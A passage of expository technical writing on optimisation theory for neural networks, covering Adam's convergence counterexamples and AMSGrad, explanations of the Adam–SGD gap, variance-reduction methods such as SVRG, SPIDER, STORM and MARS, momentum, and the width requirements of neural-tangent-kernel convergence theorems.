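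People don't train networks with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem of this kind on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. The defaults, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, satisfy this condition, since √0.999 is about 0.9995. The construction makes the large gradient larger and rarer, so that its contribution to vₜ decays before the next one. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to +1. It also did so when the large slope occurred at random with a probability of 1 per cent.

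Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, removed the condition on β₁ and β₂ and extended the result to AdamW and Muon. The slopes in their counterexample are 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small number that depends on the settings. But the failure can be tiny. At Adam's default settings, δ must be below about 0.00005 by their formulas, so the average regret, 2δ/3, is less than 0.00004.

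In all these examples, a few large gradients oppose many small ones. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) proved in *Adam symmetry theorem* that, for a class of quadratic problems, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. Sign descent, a simpler method, shows why symmetry matters. It moves every parameter by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient, as Adam does if β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero. Suppose the data are 0, 0 and 3, and the task is to find the number with the smallest average squared error. The answer is the mean, 1, but sign descent moves towards 0 on two of the three data points.

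### AMSGrad

AMSGrad changes one line of Adam. It keeps the largest vₜ so far,

Vₜ = max(Vₜ₋₁, vₜ)

and divides by √Vₜ instead of √vₜ. The effective learning rate can then never rise, so the bracket in the proof is never negative. In the example with C = 3, Vₜ stays near 8.21 and the parameter drifts left, towards the correct answer.

AMSGrad, the proposed repair to Adam, also had a flawed proof. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that the proof treated settings that change during the run as if they were equal, an error also present in Kingma and Ba's proof. They supplied a new proof and a modified algorithm. *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020) then showed that β₁ need not decay, which brought the theorem closer to practice.

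These guarantees require convex losses and a shrinking learning rate. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2024) includes AMSGrad among the methods that can fail to converge if the learning rate does not shrink to zero. Reddi and colleagues used a constant learning rate in their neural-network experiments, so their theorem did not apply to those experiments.

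In those experiments AMSGrad reached a lower loss than Adam on logistic regression and on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. Reddi and colleagues called the study preliminary, and the advantage did not hold up well. The 2018 post on AdamW and super-convergence reported that AMSGrad had not helped in any of its experiments.

One likely reason is that a single unusual batch can shorten AMSGrad's steps for the rest of the run. Suppose a parameter's gradients normally have size 1 and one batch produces a gradient of 100. With β₂ = 0.999, vₜ jumps from 1 to about 11, which makes the steps 3.3 times shorter. Adam's steps return to nearly their old length within a few thousand iterations, but AMSGrad's stay short unless the engineer raises α.

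### Choosing the problem before the settings

The counterexample holds for the settings that people use, yet their runs succeed. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains this by the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then build a problem on which Adam fails, whereas engineers start with a problem and then tune the settings. Each choice of settings can have a problem on which Adam fails, even if each problem has settings with which Adam converges.

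The same is true of gradient descent. Whatever the learning rate, gradient descent diverges on a steep enough parabola, but it converges on any given parabola if the learning rate is below 2/L, where L is the parabola's curvature. Researchers don't treat this divergence as a reason to give up gradient descent.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues fix the number of batches n in the dataset, the smoothness constant, and two constants that limit how large the batch gradients can be relative to the full gradient. They prove that Adam approaches a neighbourhood of the stationary points if β₁ < √β₂, β₂ is above a threshold that depends on n, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Under the strong growth condition from the previous section, the gradient norm tends to zero. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity on a problem in the same class.

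They also tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two image datasets. Bad settings did far less harm there than on a convex function built to defeat Adam. When both values were small, the error on the image datasets was about 1.4 times as high as in the good region, compared with 70 times as high on the convex function.

This reconciles the theorems with each other more than with practice. In the journal version, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, the threshold for shuffled data is

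β₂ ≥ 1 − c(1 − β₁ⁿ)/n^5.5

where c is a constant no larger than 1. Even at c = 1 and β₁ = 0.9, the default β₂ = 0.999 is too low once the data fill three batches. With 10,000 batches, β₂ could differ from 1 by no more than 10⁻²², which means a memory of 10²² steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that the threshold is sufficient and that they don't claim it is tight. But the theorem as it stands does not cover an ordinary training run.

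Its qualitative prediction has held up better. The threshold rises with n, so smaller batches should need a larger β₂. The 2022 paper advised engineers to increase β₂ when Adam works badly, and several teams that train language models have since reported that this helps with small batches. For one model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 1,024, and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. A rule of thumb from 2025 raises β₂ to the power B₂/B₁ when the batch size changes from B₁ to B₂, so that Adam's memory of past gradients covers the same number of training examples. Going from 1,024 to 64 would turn 0.95 into about 0.997. When 0.95 already works, 0.999 can do worse.

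### Heavy-tailed noise and the batch-size test

Adam often beats SGD, and a proof that it converges does not explain why. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) proposed that heavy-tailed gradient noise is one cause. Under such noise, one extreme batch can cause a very large SGD update, while Adam's division by recent gradient size limits the update, as gradient clipping does. They proved matching upper and lower bounds on convergence rates under this noise. They also found that the noise had heavier tails on language tasks, where Adam's advantage is largest, than on image tasks.

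This is only a correlation. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the noise to test whether robustness to it explains Adam's advantage. If it does, the advantage should shrink as batches grow and largely vanish when each batch is the whole dataset. They trained networks on two image tasks and three language tasks, increasing the batch size roughly fourfold at a time up to the full dataset. They tuned the learning rate for each batch size and repeated each run with three random seeds.

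Adam's advantage over SGD did not shrink as the batch size increased, and on the language tasks it grew when runs were compared after similar numbers of steps. Beyond a certain size, larger batches hardly changed SGD's progress per step, but they let Adam reach the same loss in fewer steps. Sign descent did badly with small batches, but with full batches and momentum it closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam.

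This is strong evidence against noise as the main cause on these tasks. The models were small, and the experiment did not test whether heavy tails matter when batches are small, but later work makes that doubtful too. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković and colleagues (2025) trained language models with the number of tokens fixed at 1.3 billion. SGD did poorly with large batches, but with small ones it came close to Adam and could beat it. Small batches make gradients noisier, so the heavy-tail explanation predicts that they would increase Adam's advantage, but they reduced it.

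### Rare words, and cases without them

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, studied rare words rather than rare batches. If a word makes up one token in 10,000, its examples contribute only a ten-thousandth of the average loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters specific to that word very slowly, while sign descent moves them as far as any others. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues found that with gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on rare words than on frequent ones, and that rarity mattered less with Adam. They reproduced the effect in image networks and linear models by making some classes rare, and proved a version of it for a simple model with infinitely small steps.

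Adam fails in the counterexample because the division reduces the influence of a rare, large gradient. The same division also enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are always small, which helps here.

Rare classes can therefore produce a gap between Adam and SGD, but they are not the only cause. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on text, images, DNA and molecules, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both.

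| Model and data | Batch size | SGD's final training loss compared with Adam's |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, web text | 1,024 | 8% higher |
| Same, with convolutions in place of attention | 1,024 | 10% higher |
| Transformer, DNA with five tokens, nearly all equally common | 256 | 11% higher |
| Transformer, predicting a number for each molecule (no classes) | 1,024 | 20% higher |
| Transformer, images with many rare classes | 256 | 12% lower |

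Adam did better than SGD on DNA data, which has almost no rare words, and SGD did better on images with many rare classes. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also repeated an image experiment from the 2024 study. With a more modern network and gradient clipping, the gap in training loss between the two optimisers fell from 0.183 to 0.012. In another test, they changed an image network step by step. SGD's loss was 13 per cent lower than Adam's at the start, but 12 per cent higher after they had replaced the normalisation type, activation function and convolution type.

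In every setting, with the number of training examples fixed, larger batches shifted the advantage towards Adam, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied greatly. Adam was already better on DNA at a batch size of 1, while SGD was still better on one image network at 65,536.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues offer a theory of this pattern, based on convergence bounds for simplified versions of the two methods. Depending on the constants in these bounds, the theory allows SGD to perform better at every batch size, Adam to perform better at every batch size, or Adam to overtake SGD as batches grow. It rules out only SGD overtaking Adam as batches grow. The experiments are consistent with the theory, but they did not measure the constants needed to predict which outcome will occur. The bounds also assume smoothness and bounded noise variance, and the measurements in the previous section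 give little reason to trust these assumptions.

### What each result told engineers

Engineers could learn little from the original theorem that Kingma and Ba's experiments had not already shown. It did not cover neural networks, so people training them lost no guarantee when it failed. Some authors kept using it. *AdaInject* (2021) relies on one of the lemmas in which Reddi and colleagues had found problems, and a 2025 lecture note, *Machine Learning*, still states that Adam's regret grows no faster than √T.

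The counterexample was more useful because it identified a real weakness in Adam, which can lose information from rare but important gradients. Reddi and colleagues noted that this weakness explains why a large β₂ is advisable. The later work on batch size made this advice more specific, so a user whose runs fail with small batches can now check β₂ first.

AMSGrad has a guarantee for convex problems, but it does not reliably improve on Adam for the networks that engineers train. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020) describes it as widely used to understand the success of adaptive methods, so some of the theory meant to explain Adam concerns an algorithm that few engineers run. When Dereich, Do and colleagues looked up the 28 language models that scored highest on one public index, every optimiser the developers had disclosed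 was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

The error led to many papers and little change in practice, which is close to what the Goodhart reading predicts. The exception is the advice on β₂, which came from asking how the method fails. Engineers looking for a faster optimiser still have to rely on comparisons such as *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which tested 11 methods under careful tuning. Two newer methods, AdEMAMix and MARS, performed best on models with 720 million parameters.

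## Faster proven rates that did not speed up training

In the 2010s, theorists developed variance-reduction methods and proved that they need far fewer gradient evaluations than SGD, but these methods mostly did not speed up the training of deep networks. In theory they should, because they remove gradient noise with little extra computation, and this noise keeps the bound in the basic theorem for SGD from falling to zero. By contrast, engineers use momentum in most training runs, although the standard theorems show no benefit from it.

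### How SVRG removes noise

The simplest method is SVRG, short for stochastic variance-reduced gradient, which Johnson and Zhang introduced in 2013. It has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the current parameters, the snapshot w̃, and compute the gradient of the full loss there, ∇f(w̃).
2. Pick a random example i and compute its gradient twice, at the current parameters w and at the snapshot.
3. Take a step against ∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w̃) + ∇f(w̃).
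4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for one pass through the data (an epoch), then take a new snapshot.

The last two terms in step 3 cancel on average, so the estimate is still unbiased. Together they subtract example i's error at the snapshot, in the hope that its error at w is nearly the same.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and two training examples with gradients w and 3(w − 10). At the snapshot w̃ = 5, the gradients are 5 and −15, and their average is −5. At w = 5.1, they are 5.1 and −14.7, and their average is −4.8, so SGD's estimate is off by 9.9 whichever example it uses. SVRG's estimates are 5.1 − 5 − 5 = −4.9 and −14.7 + 15 − 5 = −4.7, which are both off by 0.1. At w = 7.5, which is further from the snapshot, SVRG's error is 2.5 and SGD's is 7.5.

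The correction can also roughly double the variance. This happens when w is so far from the snapshot that an example's gradients at the two points are unrelated, so subtracting one from the other adds noise instead of cancelling it.

### From ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³

These theorems count the gradient evaluations, each for one example at one point, needed to find a point where the gradient norm is at most ε. SGD needs on the order of ε⁻⁴. *SPIDER* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2018) reduced this to ε⁻³, or to √n·ε⁻² for a dataset of n examples if that is smaller. At ε = 0.01, going from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³ lowers the count from 100 million to one million, ignoring constants.

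SPIDER has no fixed snapshot. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient and updates it with the change over the latest step:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + ∇fᵢ(wₜ) − ∇fᵢ(wₜ₋₁)

If steps are short, each change is small and so is its error. But the errors add up, so from time to time the method starts again with a large batch.

As a rough example, let the noise variance be 1 and ε = 0.01, and suppose each gradient estimate needs a squared error of about ε² = 0.0001. SGD achieves this with batches of 10,000 examples. SPIDER takes steps so short that an example's gradient changes by at most about 0.01, so updating the previous gradient estimate with 100 examples adds at most about 0.000001 to the squared error. These errors take about 100 steps to add up to 0.0001, so SPIDER needs a batch of 10,000 only once every 100 steps. Each of the other steps needs 200 gradient evaluations (100 examples at two points).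 The average is about 300 evaluations per step, about 33 times fewer than SGD needs.

Cutkosky and Orabona (2019), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, removed the need for large batches. Their method, STORM, lets old errors fade:

dₜ = a∇fᵢ(wₜ) + (1 − a)[dₜ₋₁ + ∇fᵢ(wₜ) − ∇fᵢ(wₜ₋₁)]

Here a is a small number. Without the last two terms, this is ordinary momentum. After T steps, STORM's bound on the gradient norm is of order T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/4) for SGD. This is the same improvement as reducing the number of steps needed to reach a gradient norm of ε from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻³.

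### The assumption behind the better rate

The count above relied on each *example's* gradient changing little over a short step. Ordinary smoothness restricts only the gradient of the full loss. The ε⁻³ rate needs a stronger condition, mean-squared smoothness:

E‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(v)‖² ≤ L̄²‖w − v‖² for all w and v

The algorithm must also be able to evaluate the same example at two points.

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that the faster rate requires this condition. Without it, every algorithm that relies on noisy gradients needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ evaluations in the worst case, so SGD is optimal up to a constant. The condition lowers this bound to order ε⁻³, which SPIDER attains. Their proof constructs a loss whose relevant coordinates an algorithm can discover only one after another. Because of the noise, only a fraction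 ε²/σ² of queries reveal the next coordinate, which is one in 10,000 if ε = 0.01 and σ² = 1.

The constants in their bounds can also cancel the saving, which is of order (L/L̄)·(σ/ε), where L̄ is never smaller than L. Suppose one example in 10,000 has a curvature of 10,000 and the loss on the others is flat. Then L = 1 and L̄ = 100, so if σ/ε = 100, there is no saving.

These matching bounds describe the hardest loss in a very large class, though, and a real network's loss may be nothing like it.

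### What happened on image networks

In *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, Defazio and Bottou (2018) tested whether SVRG reduces gradient noise in real networks. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the variance of SVRG's gradient estimate with SGD's at several points in each epoch. SVRG needs about three times as much computation per step as SGD, because it computes two gradients and also needs the snapshot pass. It must therefore cut the variance to less than a third of SGD's to justify the extra computation.

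| Network | Parameters | SVRG's variance before the first cut in the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, an older design | 62,000 | 2 to 4 times lower than SGD's in early training |
| Small ResNet-18 | 69,000 | Somewhat lower halfway through early epochs |
| DenseNet | 1.5 million | Higher than SGD's for most of each epoch |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | Higher than SGD's for most of each epoch |

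Three common techniques interfere with the method. Data augmentation randomly crops or flips each picture, so the gradients at the snapshot and at the current parameters may be computed on different versions of the same picture. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one example depend on the others in its batch. It also keeps running averages, and training can diverge if these mix statistics from the snapshot and the current parameters. Dropout switches off random units, and the two gradients are less alike when different units are off at the snapshot.

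Defazio and Bottou found ways to use SVRG with all three techniques. They reused the same crops and flips, restored the normalisation statistics after each snapshot evaluation, and proposed reusing the dropout pattern. The results in the table include the first two fixes, and their networks did not use dropout, so the three techniques cannot be the main reason SVRG failed.

The remaining problem was that the parameters moved too fast. DenseNet's parameters moved away from their snapshot much faster than LeNet's, while the gradient changed by a similar amount per unit of distance in both. More frequent snapshots would not have helped enough. Just 11 per cent of the way through an epoch, the variance in the two large networks was already higher than SGD's, and taking snapshots that often would have made training require about ten times as much computation.

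SVRG trained LeNet slightly faster than SGD, but it was slightly slower on DenseNet and on ResNet-18 with ImageNet, even without counting the extra computation. Turning it on only late in training did not improve test accuracy either. Defazio and Bottou suggest that earlier successes were misleading because they came from small networks trained on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits.

Reducing noise was a reasonable aim, since other researchers had done so with larger batches and could then raise the learning rate up to 30-fold. But the saving in the proofs comes from short steps, and these networks trained best with long ones.

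STORM avoids old snapshots, but there was little evidence that it sped up training. In Cutkosky and Orabona's test on CIFAR-10, it lowered the training loss somewhat faster per iteration than Adam and AdaGrad, but each STORM iteration needs two gradients, while Adam and AdaGrad need only one.

### MARS and language models

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, argued that variance reduction deserved another try because developers of language models now rarely use augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout. That does not address the fast-moving parameters, but MARS builds on STORM, whose reference point is only one step old. It replaces the gradient in AdamW with

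cₜ = ∇fᵢ(wₜ) + γ · β/(1 − β) · [∇fᵢ(wₜ) − ∇fᵢ(wₜ₋₁)]

where i now stands for a batch and β is the momentum setting. With γ = 0 this is ordinary AdamW, and with γ = 1 it includes STORM's full correction. The method also clips cₜ.

On a GPT-2 model with 770 million parameters, AdamW needed 50 billion tokens to reach a validation loss of 2.58, and MARS needed 28 billion. Yuan and colleagues also proved that MARS converges at a rate of T^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. A method with a better proven rate thus seemed to have finally trained a large network faster.

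The link between the theorem and the result is weak. The proof assumes bounded noise variance, smoothness for every batch, and momentum settings that change during training, though engineers usually keep them constant. More importantly, the main experiments used MARS-approx, a version that needs less computation. It reuses the gradient at wₜ₋₁ computed on the *previous* batch, so the noise in the two gradients no longer cancels.

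MARS-approx can increase the noise. If β = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and each batch has independent noise, the variance of the running average is about a third higher than with ordinary momentum. Apart from clipping, the formula at these settings is the same as Nesterov's momentum, a 1983 method that gives extra weight to the newest gradient. Yuan and colleagues found that the exact version was only slightly better than MARS-approx. The cancellation behind the T^(−1/3) rate therefore explains little of the improvement they measured.

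### Speed-ups under fair tuning

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that MARS was one of the two best methods for models with 720 million parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) also found that MARS improves on plain AdamW, but Muon beat MARS in its tests.

Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason for the difference. The most carefully tuned runs in the other benchmark used small batches, of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while theirs used at least 400,000. Smaller batches are noisier, so averaging out noise can help more. This explanation is tentative, and it does not cover the 720-million-parameter runs, which used batches of a million tokens. For those, they point to tuning. They found that higher learning rates worked better, and they tuned Muon's learning rates separately for different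 parts of the network.

Tuning also accounts for much of the speed-up that papers on new optimisers report. Many of these papers, including the MARS paper, compared their method with AdamW run at settings taken from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in those settings could make AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which is as large as the speed-up reported for many new methods.

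They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately, for models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and several amounts of data. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Methods that adjust each parameter separately, such as MARS, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast. Methods that treat each weight matrix as a whole, such as Muon, did better on small models, but were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings could also change late in a run, as the learning rate decayed, so a comparison that stopped early could misidentify the fastest method.

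Newer papers still report gains. *MARS-M* (2025) adds the MARS correction to a version of Muon and finds a steady improvement, while *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) shrinks the entries of Muon's update where the gradients are noisiest. Both results come from the papers that proposed the methods, the kind of comparison Wen and colleagues found unreliable.

### Momentum, which helps without a theorem

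Theory explains momentum in one simple case. On the function ½(100x² + y²), a valley that is steep along x and shallow along y, gradient descent with the best constant learning rate reduces the error by about 2 per cent per step. Heavy-ball momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, can eventually reduce it by about 18 per cent per step. Momentum helps because successive steps along the shallow direction reinforce each other, while steps back and forth across the steep one partly cancel.

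Beyond such quadratics, the theorems offer little support for momentum. Cutkosky and Orabona knew of no result that showed an advantage from adding momentum to SGD with noisy gradients. *Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021) notes that the guarantees for Adam and AMSGrad get worse as the momentum parameter grows. *A Lower Bound for the Heavy-Ball Method on Smooth Convex Functions* (2026) proves that even without noise, heavy-ball momentum cannot match the rate of Nesterov's method on all smooth convex losses with any settings chosen in advance. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, show that momentum can be worse than plain SGD when the best parameters drift over time, because old gradients point towards their earlier values.

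The most striking example is Kim and Yun's worst-case result, described earlier, which proves that momentum is worse by the average gradient norm, not just harder to analyse. This happens at values of β that engineers commonly use. Momentum does relatively worse as β rises, and without noise the gap grows without limit as β approaches 1. For noiseless gradient descent, they obtain the same separation using the smallest squared gradient in the run instead of the average.

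Momentum can slow optimisation even on a parabola. On f(x) = 50x², gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step. With heavy-ball momentum at β = 0.99, the error takes nearly 1,400 steps to shrink a thousandfold, even at the best learning rate, because the parameter keeps overshooting the minimum. An engineer would not normally choose momentum for this problem, but a worst-case theorem has to cover it.

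### The gradient norm as a measure of progress

Theorists use a small gradient norm as a proxy for a low loss because finding even an approximate global minimum of a general non-convex loss is intractable, but it is often a poor proxy. In the same valley, the gradient norm is 1 at both (0.01, 0) and (0, 1), but the loss is 0.005 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. Small swings in the steep direction therefore count as much as a large remaining error in the flat one. A method that swings a little while moving quickly along the valley floor has a large gradient norm, although its loss is falling.

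Tran and colleagues' measurements are further evidence that the gradient norm is a poor proxy for training progress, since their ImageNet runs improved while the norm grew. But the proxy is only one possible reason why faster proven rates did not speed up training. Kim and Yun suggest that theorists may need to change the measure of convergence, the structure they assume in the loss, or the treatment of noise. The parabola example suggests that another reason is the broad range of functions that a worst-case rate has to cover.

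Some theorists have already changed the measure. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) analyses a sign-based relative of Muon as part of an argument that separates Muon from SGD. It measures the gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values and changes the definition of smoothness to match. This measure may suit sign-based methods better because they move every parameter by the same amount. But researchers already knew that Muon worked well, and a measure chosen with that knowledge can produce the expected ranking without explaining it. The new measure would be more convincing if it correctly ranked methods that nobody had yet compared.

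An analysis that proves a worse rate can still lead to better training advice. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise in language-model pretraining grows as the parameters move away from their starting point, contrary to the usual assumption of bounded variance. Under a more realistic assumption, the minimum number of gradient evaluations rises from ε⁻⁴ to ε^(−(4+a)), where a is between 0 and 2 and depends on how fast the noise grows. With a = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is a hundred times as many evaluations. The analysis led to a simple rule of increasing the batch size with the distance from the starting point. In pretraining runs with the OLMo-2 design, this gave a lower validation loss than either small or large fixed batches for the same number of tokens, and took less than a tenth as many steps as the small batches. The size of that gain will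 remain uncertain until others have repeated the comparison with well-tuned baselines.

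## Theorems about very wide networks

In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent can bring a neural network's training loss to zero, without assuming that the loss is convex or smooth. This is a much stronger guarantee than a small gradient. The theorems instead require width, meaning a very large number of units in each layer. Their assumptions are unusually easy to check, since anyone can count the units in a network.

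### Why a wide network can reach zero loss

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of m units, whose output is

g(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣᵀx)

The weight vectors wᵣ start at random values, and training adjusts them. Each aᵣ is set randomly to +1 or −1 and, in the basic version of the theorem, stays fixed. The loss is the squared error on n examples.

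The proof follows the network's predictions instead of its weights. Let u be the list of predictions on the n training examples and y the list of correct answers. With infinitely small steps,

du/dt = H(y − u)

where H is an n × n matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∇g(xᵢ)ᵀ∇g(xⱼ). Each entry measures how much a correction on example j also changes the prediction on example i. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had introduced this function of two inputs earlier in 2018, under the name neural tangent kernel (NTK).

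If H never changed, the errors would shrink exponentially, and the smallest eigenvalue of H would set the slowest rate. Let λ₀ be that eigenvalue for an infinitely wide network. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, which is true of most datasets. But λ₀ can be very small if two inputs are nearly parallel. For two inputs of length 1, it is 0.5 when they are at right angles and about 0.0016 when the angle between them is 0.01 radians. In the second case, the network takes about 300 times as long to learn different answers for them.

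Width keeps H nearly constant. In a network with a million units, the factor 1/√m divides each unit's contribution by 1,000. If every unit's contribution before this division changes by 0.001 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 1,000,000 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 1. The predictions can therefore change substantially while each weight vector moves only slightly. H depends on the weights only through which units are active for which examples, and such small movements switch few units on or off.

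The width condition comes from comparing two distances. Ignoring constants and the chance of an unlucky start, the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2 if no weight vector moves further than about λ₀/n². During training, a weight vector moves at most about n/(λ₀√m). The proof works if the second distance is smaller than the first:

n/(λ₀√m) < λ₀/n², which means m > n⁶/λ₀⁴

When parameters move so little, the network is almost the same as its linear approximation around the starting point w₀:

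g(x; w) ≈ g(x; w₀) + ∇g(x; w₀)ᵀ(w − w₀)

This is linear in the parameters, though not in the input, so the squared error is nearly convex. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) describes the same mechanism with the inequality ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2λ(w)f(w), where f is the loss and λ(w) is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at w. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, except that λ(w) can vary. Other theorems assume that condition, but here it follows from the width and the data.

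*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extends the result to deep networks, SGD, and convolutional and residual architectures. It assumes that any two training inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. It shows that near the random starting point, the gradient is large wherever the loss is large, so this region has no saddles or poor local minima. Training finishes before the parameters leave the region.

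### Working out the width

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The language model Kimi K2 has about 10¹² parameters in total, so a single layer of the required network would have more than 10¹⁶ units for every parameter in Kimi K2.

In this setting λ₀ is at most 0.5, so dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies the width by at least 16. The full condition also divides by the cube of the permitted failure probability. For the theorem to hold for 99 per cent of random starts, this multiplies the width by another million, bringing it to at least 2.5 × 10³⁵ units before constants are included. If two of the images are as close as the pair above, 0.01 radians apart, the width rises by a further factor of at least nine billion.

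Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to keep the width small, and they acknowledge that their polynomials are "quite large" and may not apply directly to practice. They attribute most of this to a worst-case treatment of ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, state that the required width grows as n²⁴, where n is the number of training examples, and reduce this to n⁸. Nguyen then showed that a single wide layer is enough, because the proof only involves tracking the outputs of the last hidden layer. If that layer has at least n units, its outputs for the n examples can be linearly independent, in which case the final layer can fit any target values.

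| Result | Network | Width, counting only n | Units for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep | n²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu | Deep | n⁸ | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer | n⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Nguyen | Deep, one wide layer | n³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nguyen | One hidden layer | n² | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Nguyen | Deep, one wide layer, special starting point | n | 50,000 |

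Some of these results require more width than the exponents suggest. Zou and Gu point out that λ₀ may itself shrink as n grows. If φ is the smallest distance between two inputs, λ₀ is only guaranteed to be at least of order φ/n², which turns n⁶/λ₀⁴ into n¹⁴/φ⁴. Nguyen's n³ is multiplied by the cube of the input dimension or of the other layers' width, whichever is larger. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so this factor is at least 29 billion. The result in the last row needs only 50,000 units, but training must start with the output weights at zero and the other weights scaled up until certain inequalities hold, which engineers don't do in practice.

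Logarithmic factors can increase the required width just as much. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, proved that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is safely above zero at the start of training if the network has about as many parameters as examples, "up to logarithmic factors". For n = 50,000 examples, that suggests layers of √50,000, or about 224 units. But the condition contains the eighth power of log n, which is about 190 million here and raises the figure to about three million units in each of the last two hidden layers. The eigenvalue result applies only at the start of training, and their convergence guarantee for gradient descent again needs a suitably chosen initialisation.

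A bound on the total number of parameters can look more achievable. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes an earlier result that requires the number of parameters to exceed the square of the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, that means more than 2.5 billion parameters, a realistic size for a language model but far more than people use for such small images.

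Theorems can require much less width if they assume more about the data. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) showed this for classification with one hidden layer in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. The width they need grows only like a power of log n, and their guarantee covers new data as well as training data. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019) extended this to deep networks in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* Ji and Telgarsky's proof relies on the margin by which the infinite-width kernel separates the classes, which differs between true and random labels. By contrast, the n⁶ theorem of Du and colleagues holds for any bounded labels. They used random labels in their experiment on 1,000 random points, in which wider networks trained faster and their weights moved less.

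### Do real networks behave this way?

The width the theorems require is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a far narrower real network could still behave as they describe. Several groups therefore checked directly whether the parameters barely move and the kernel stays fixed during training.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named this behaviour "lazy training" in 2019 and showed that its real cause is the scale of the model's output, not width. We can see this in the two-weight network by multiplying its output by a constant c, so that it computes c·w₁w₂. Suppose training starts at (1, 0), with infinitely small steps, and the correct output is 1. With c = 1, the weights end near (1.27, 0.79), and the kernel, which is proportional to w₁² + w₂², more than doubles. With c = 100, they end near (1, 0.01), and the kernel grows by only 0.02 per cent. Training reaches zero loss in both cases, but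 it is lazy only when c = 100.

Chizat and colleagues then used this scale to push standard convolutional networks into lazy training on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy fell. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on hard tasks. Practical networks may still be partly lazy.

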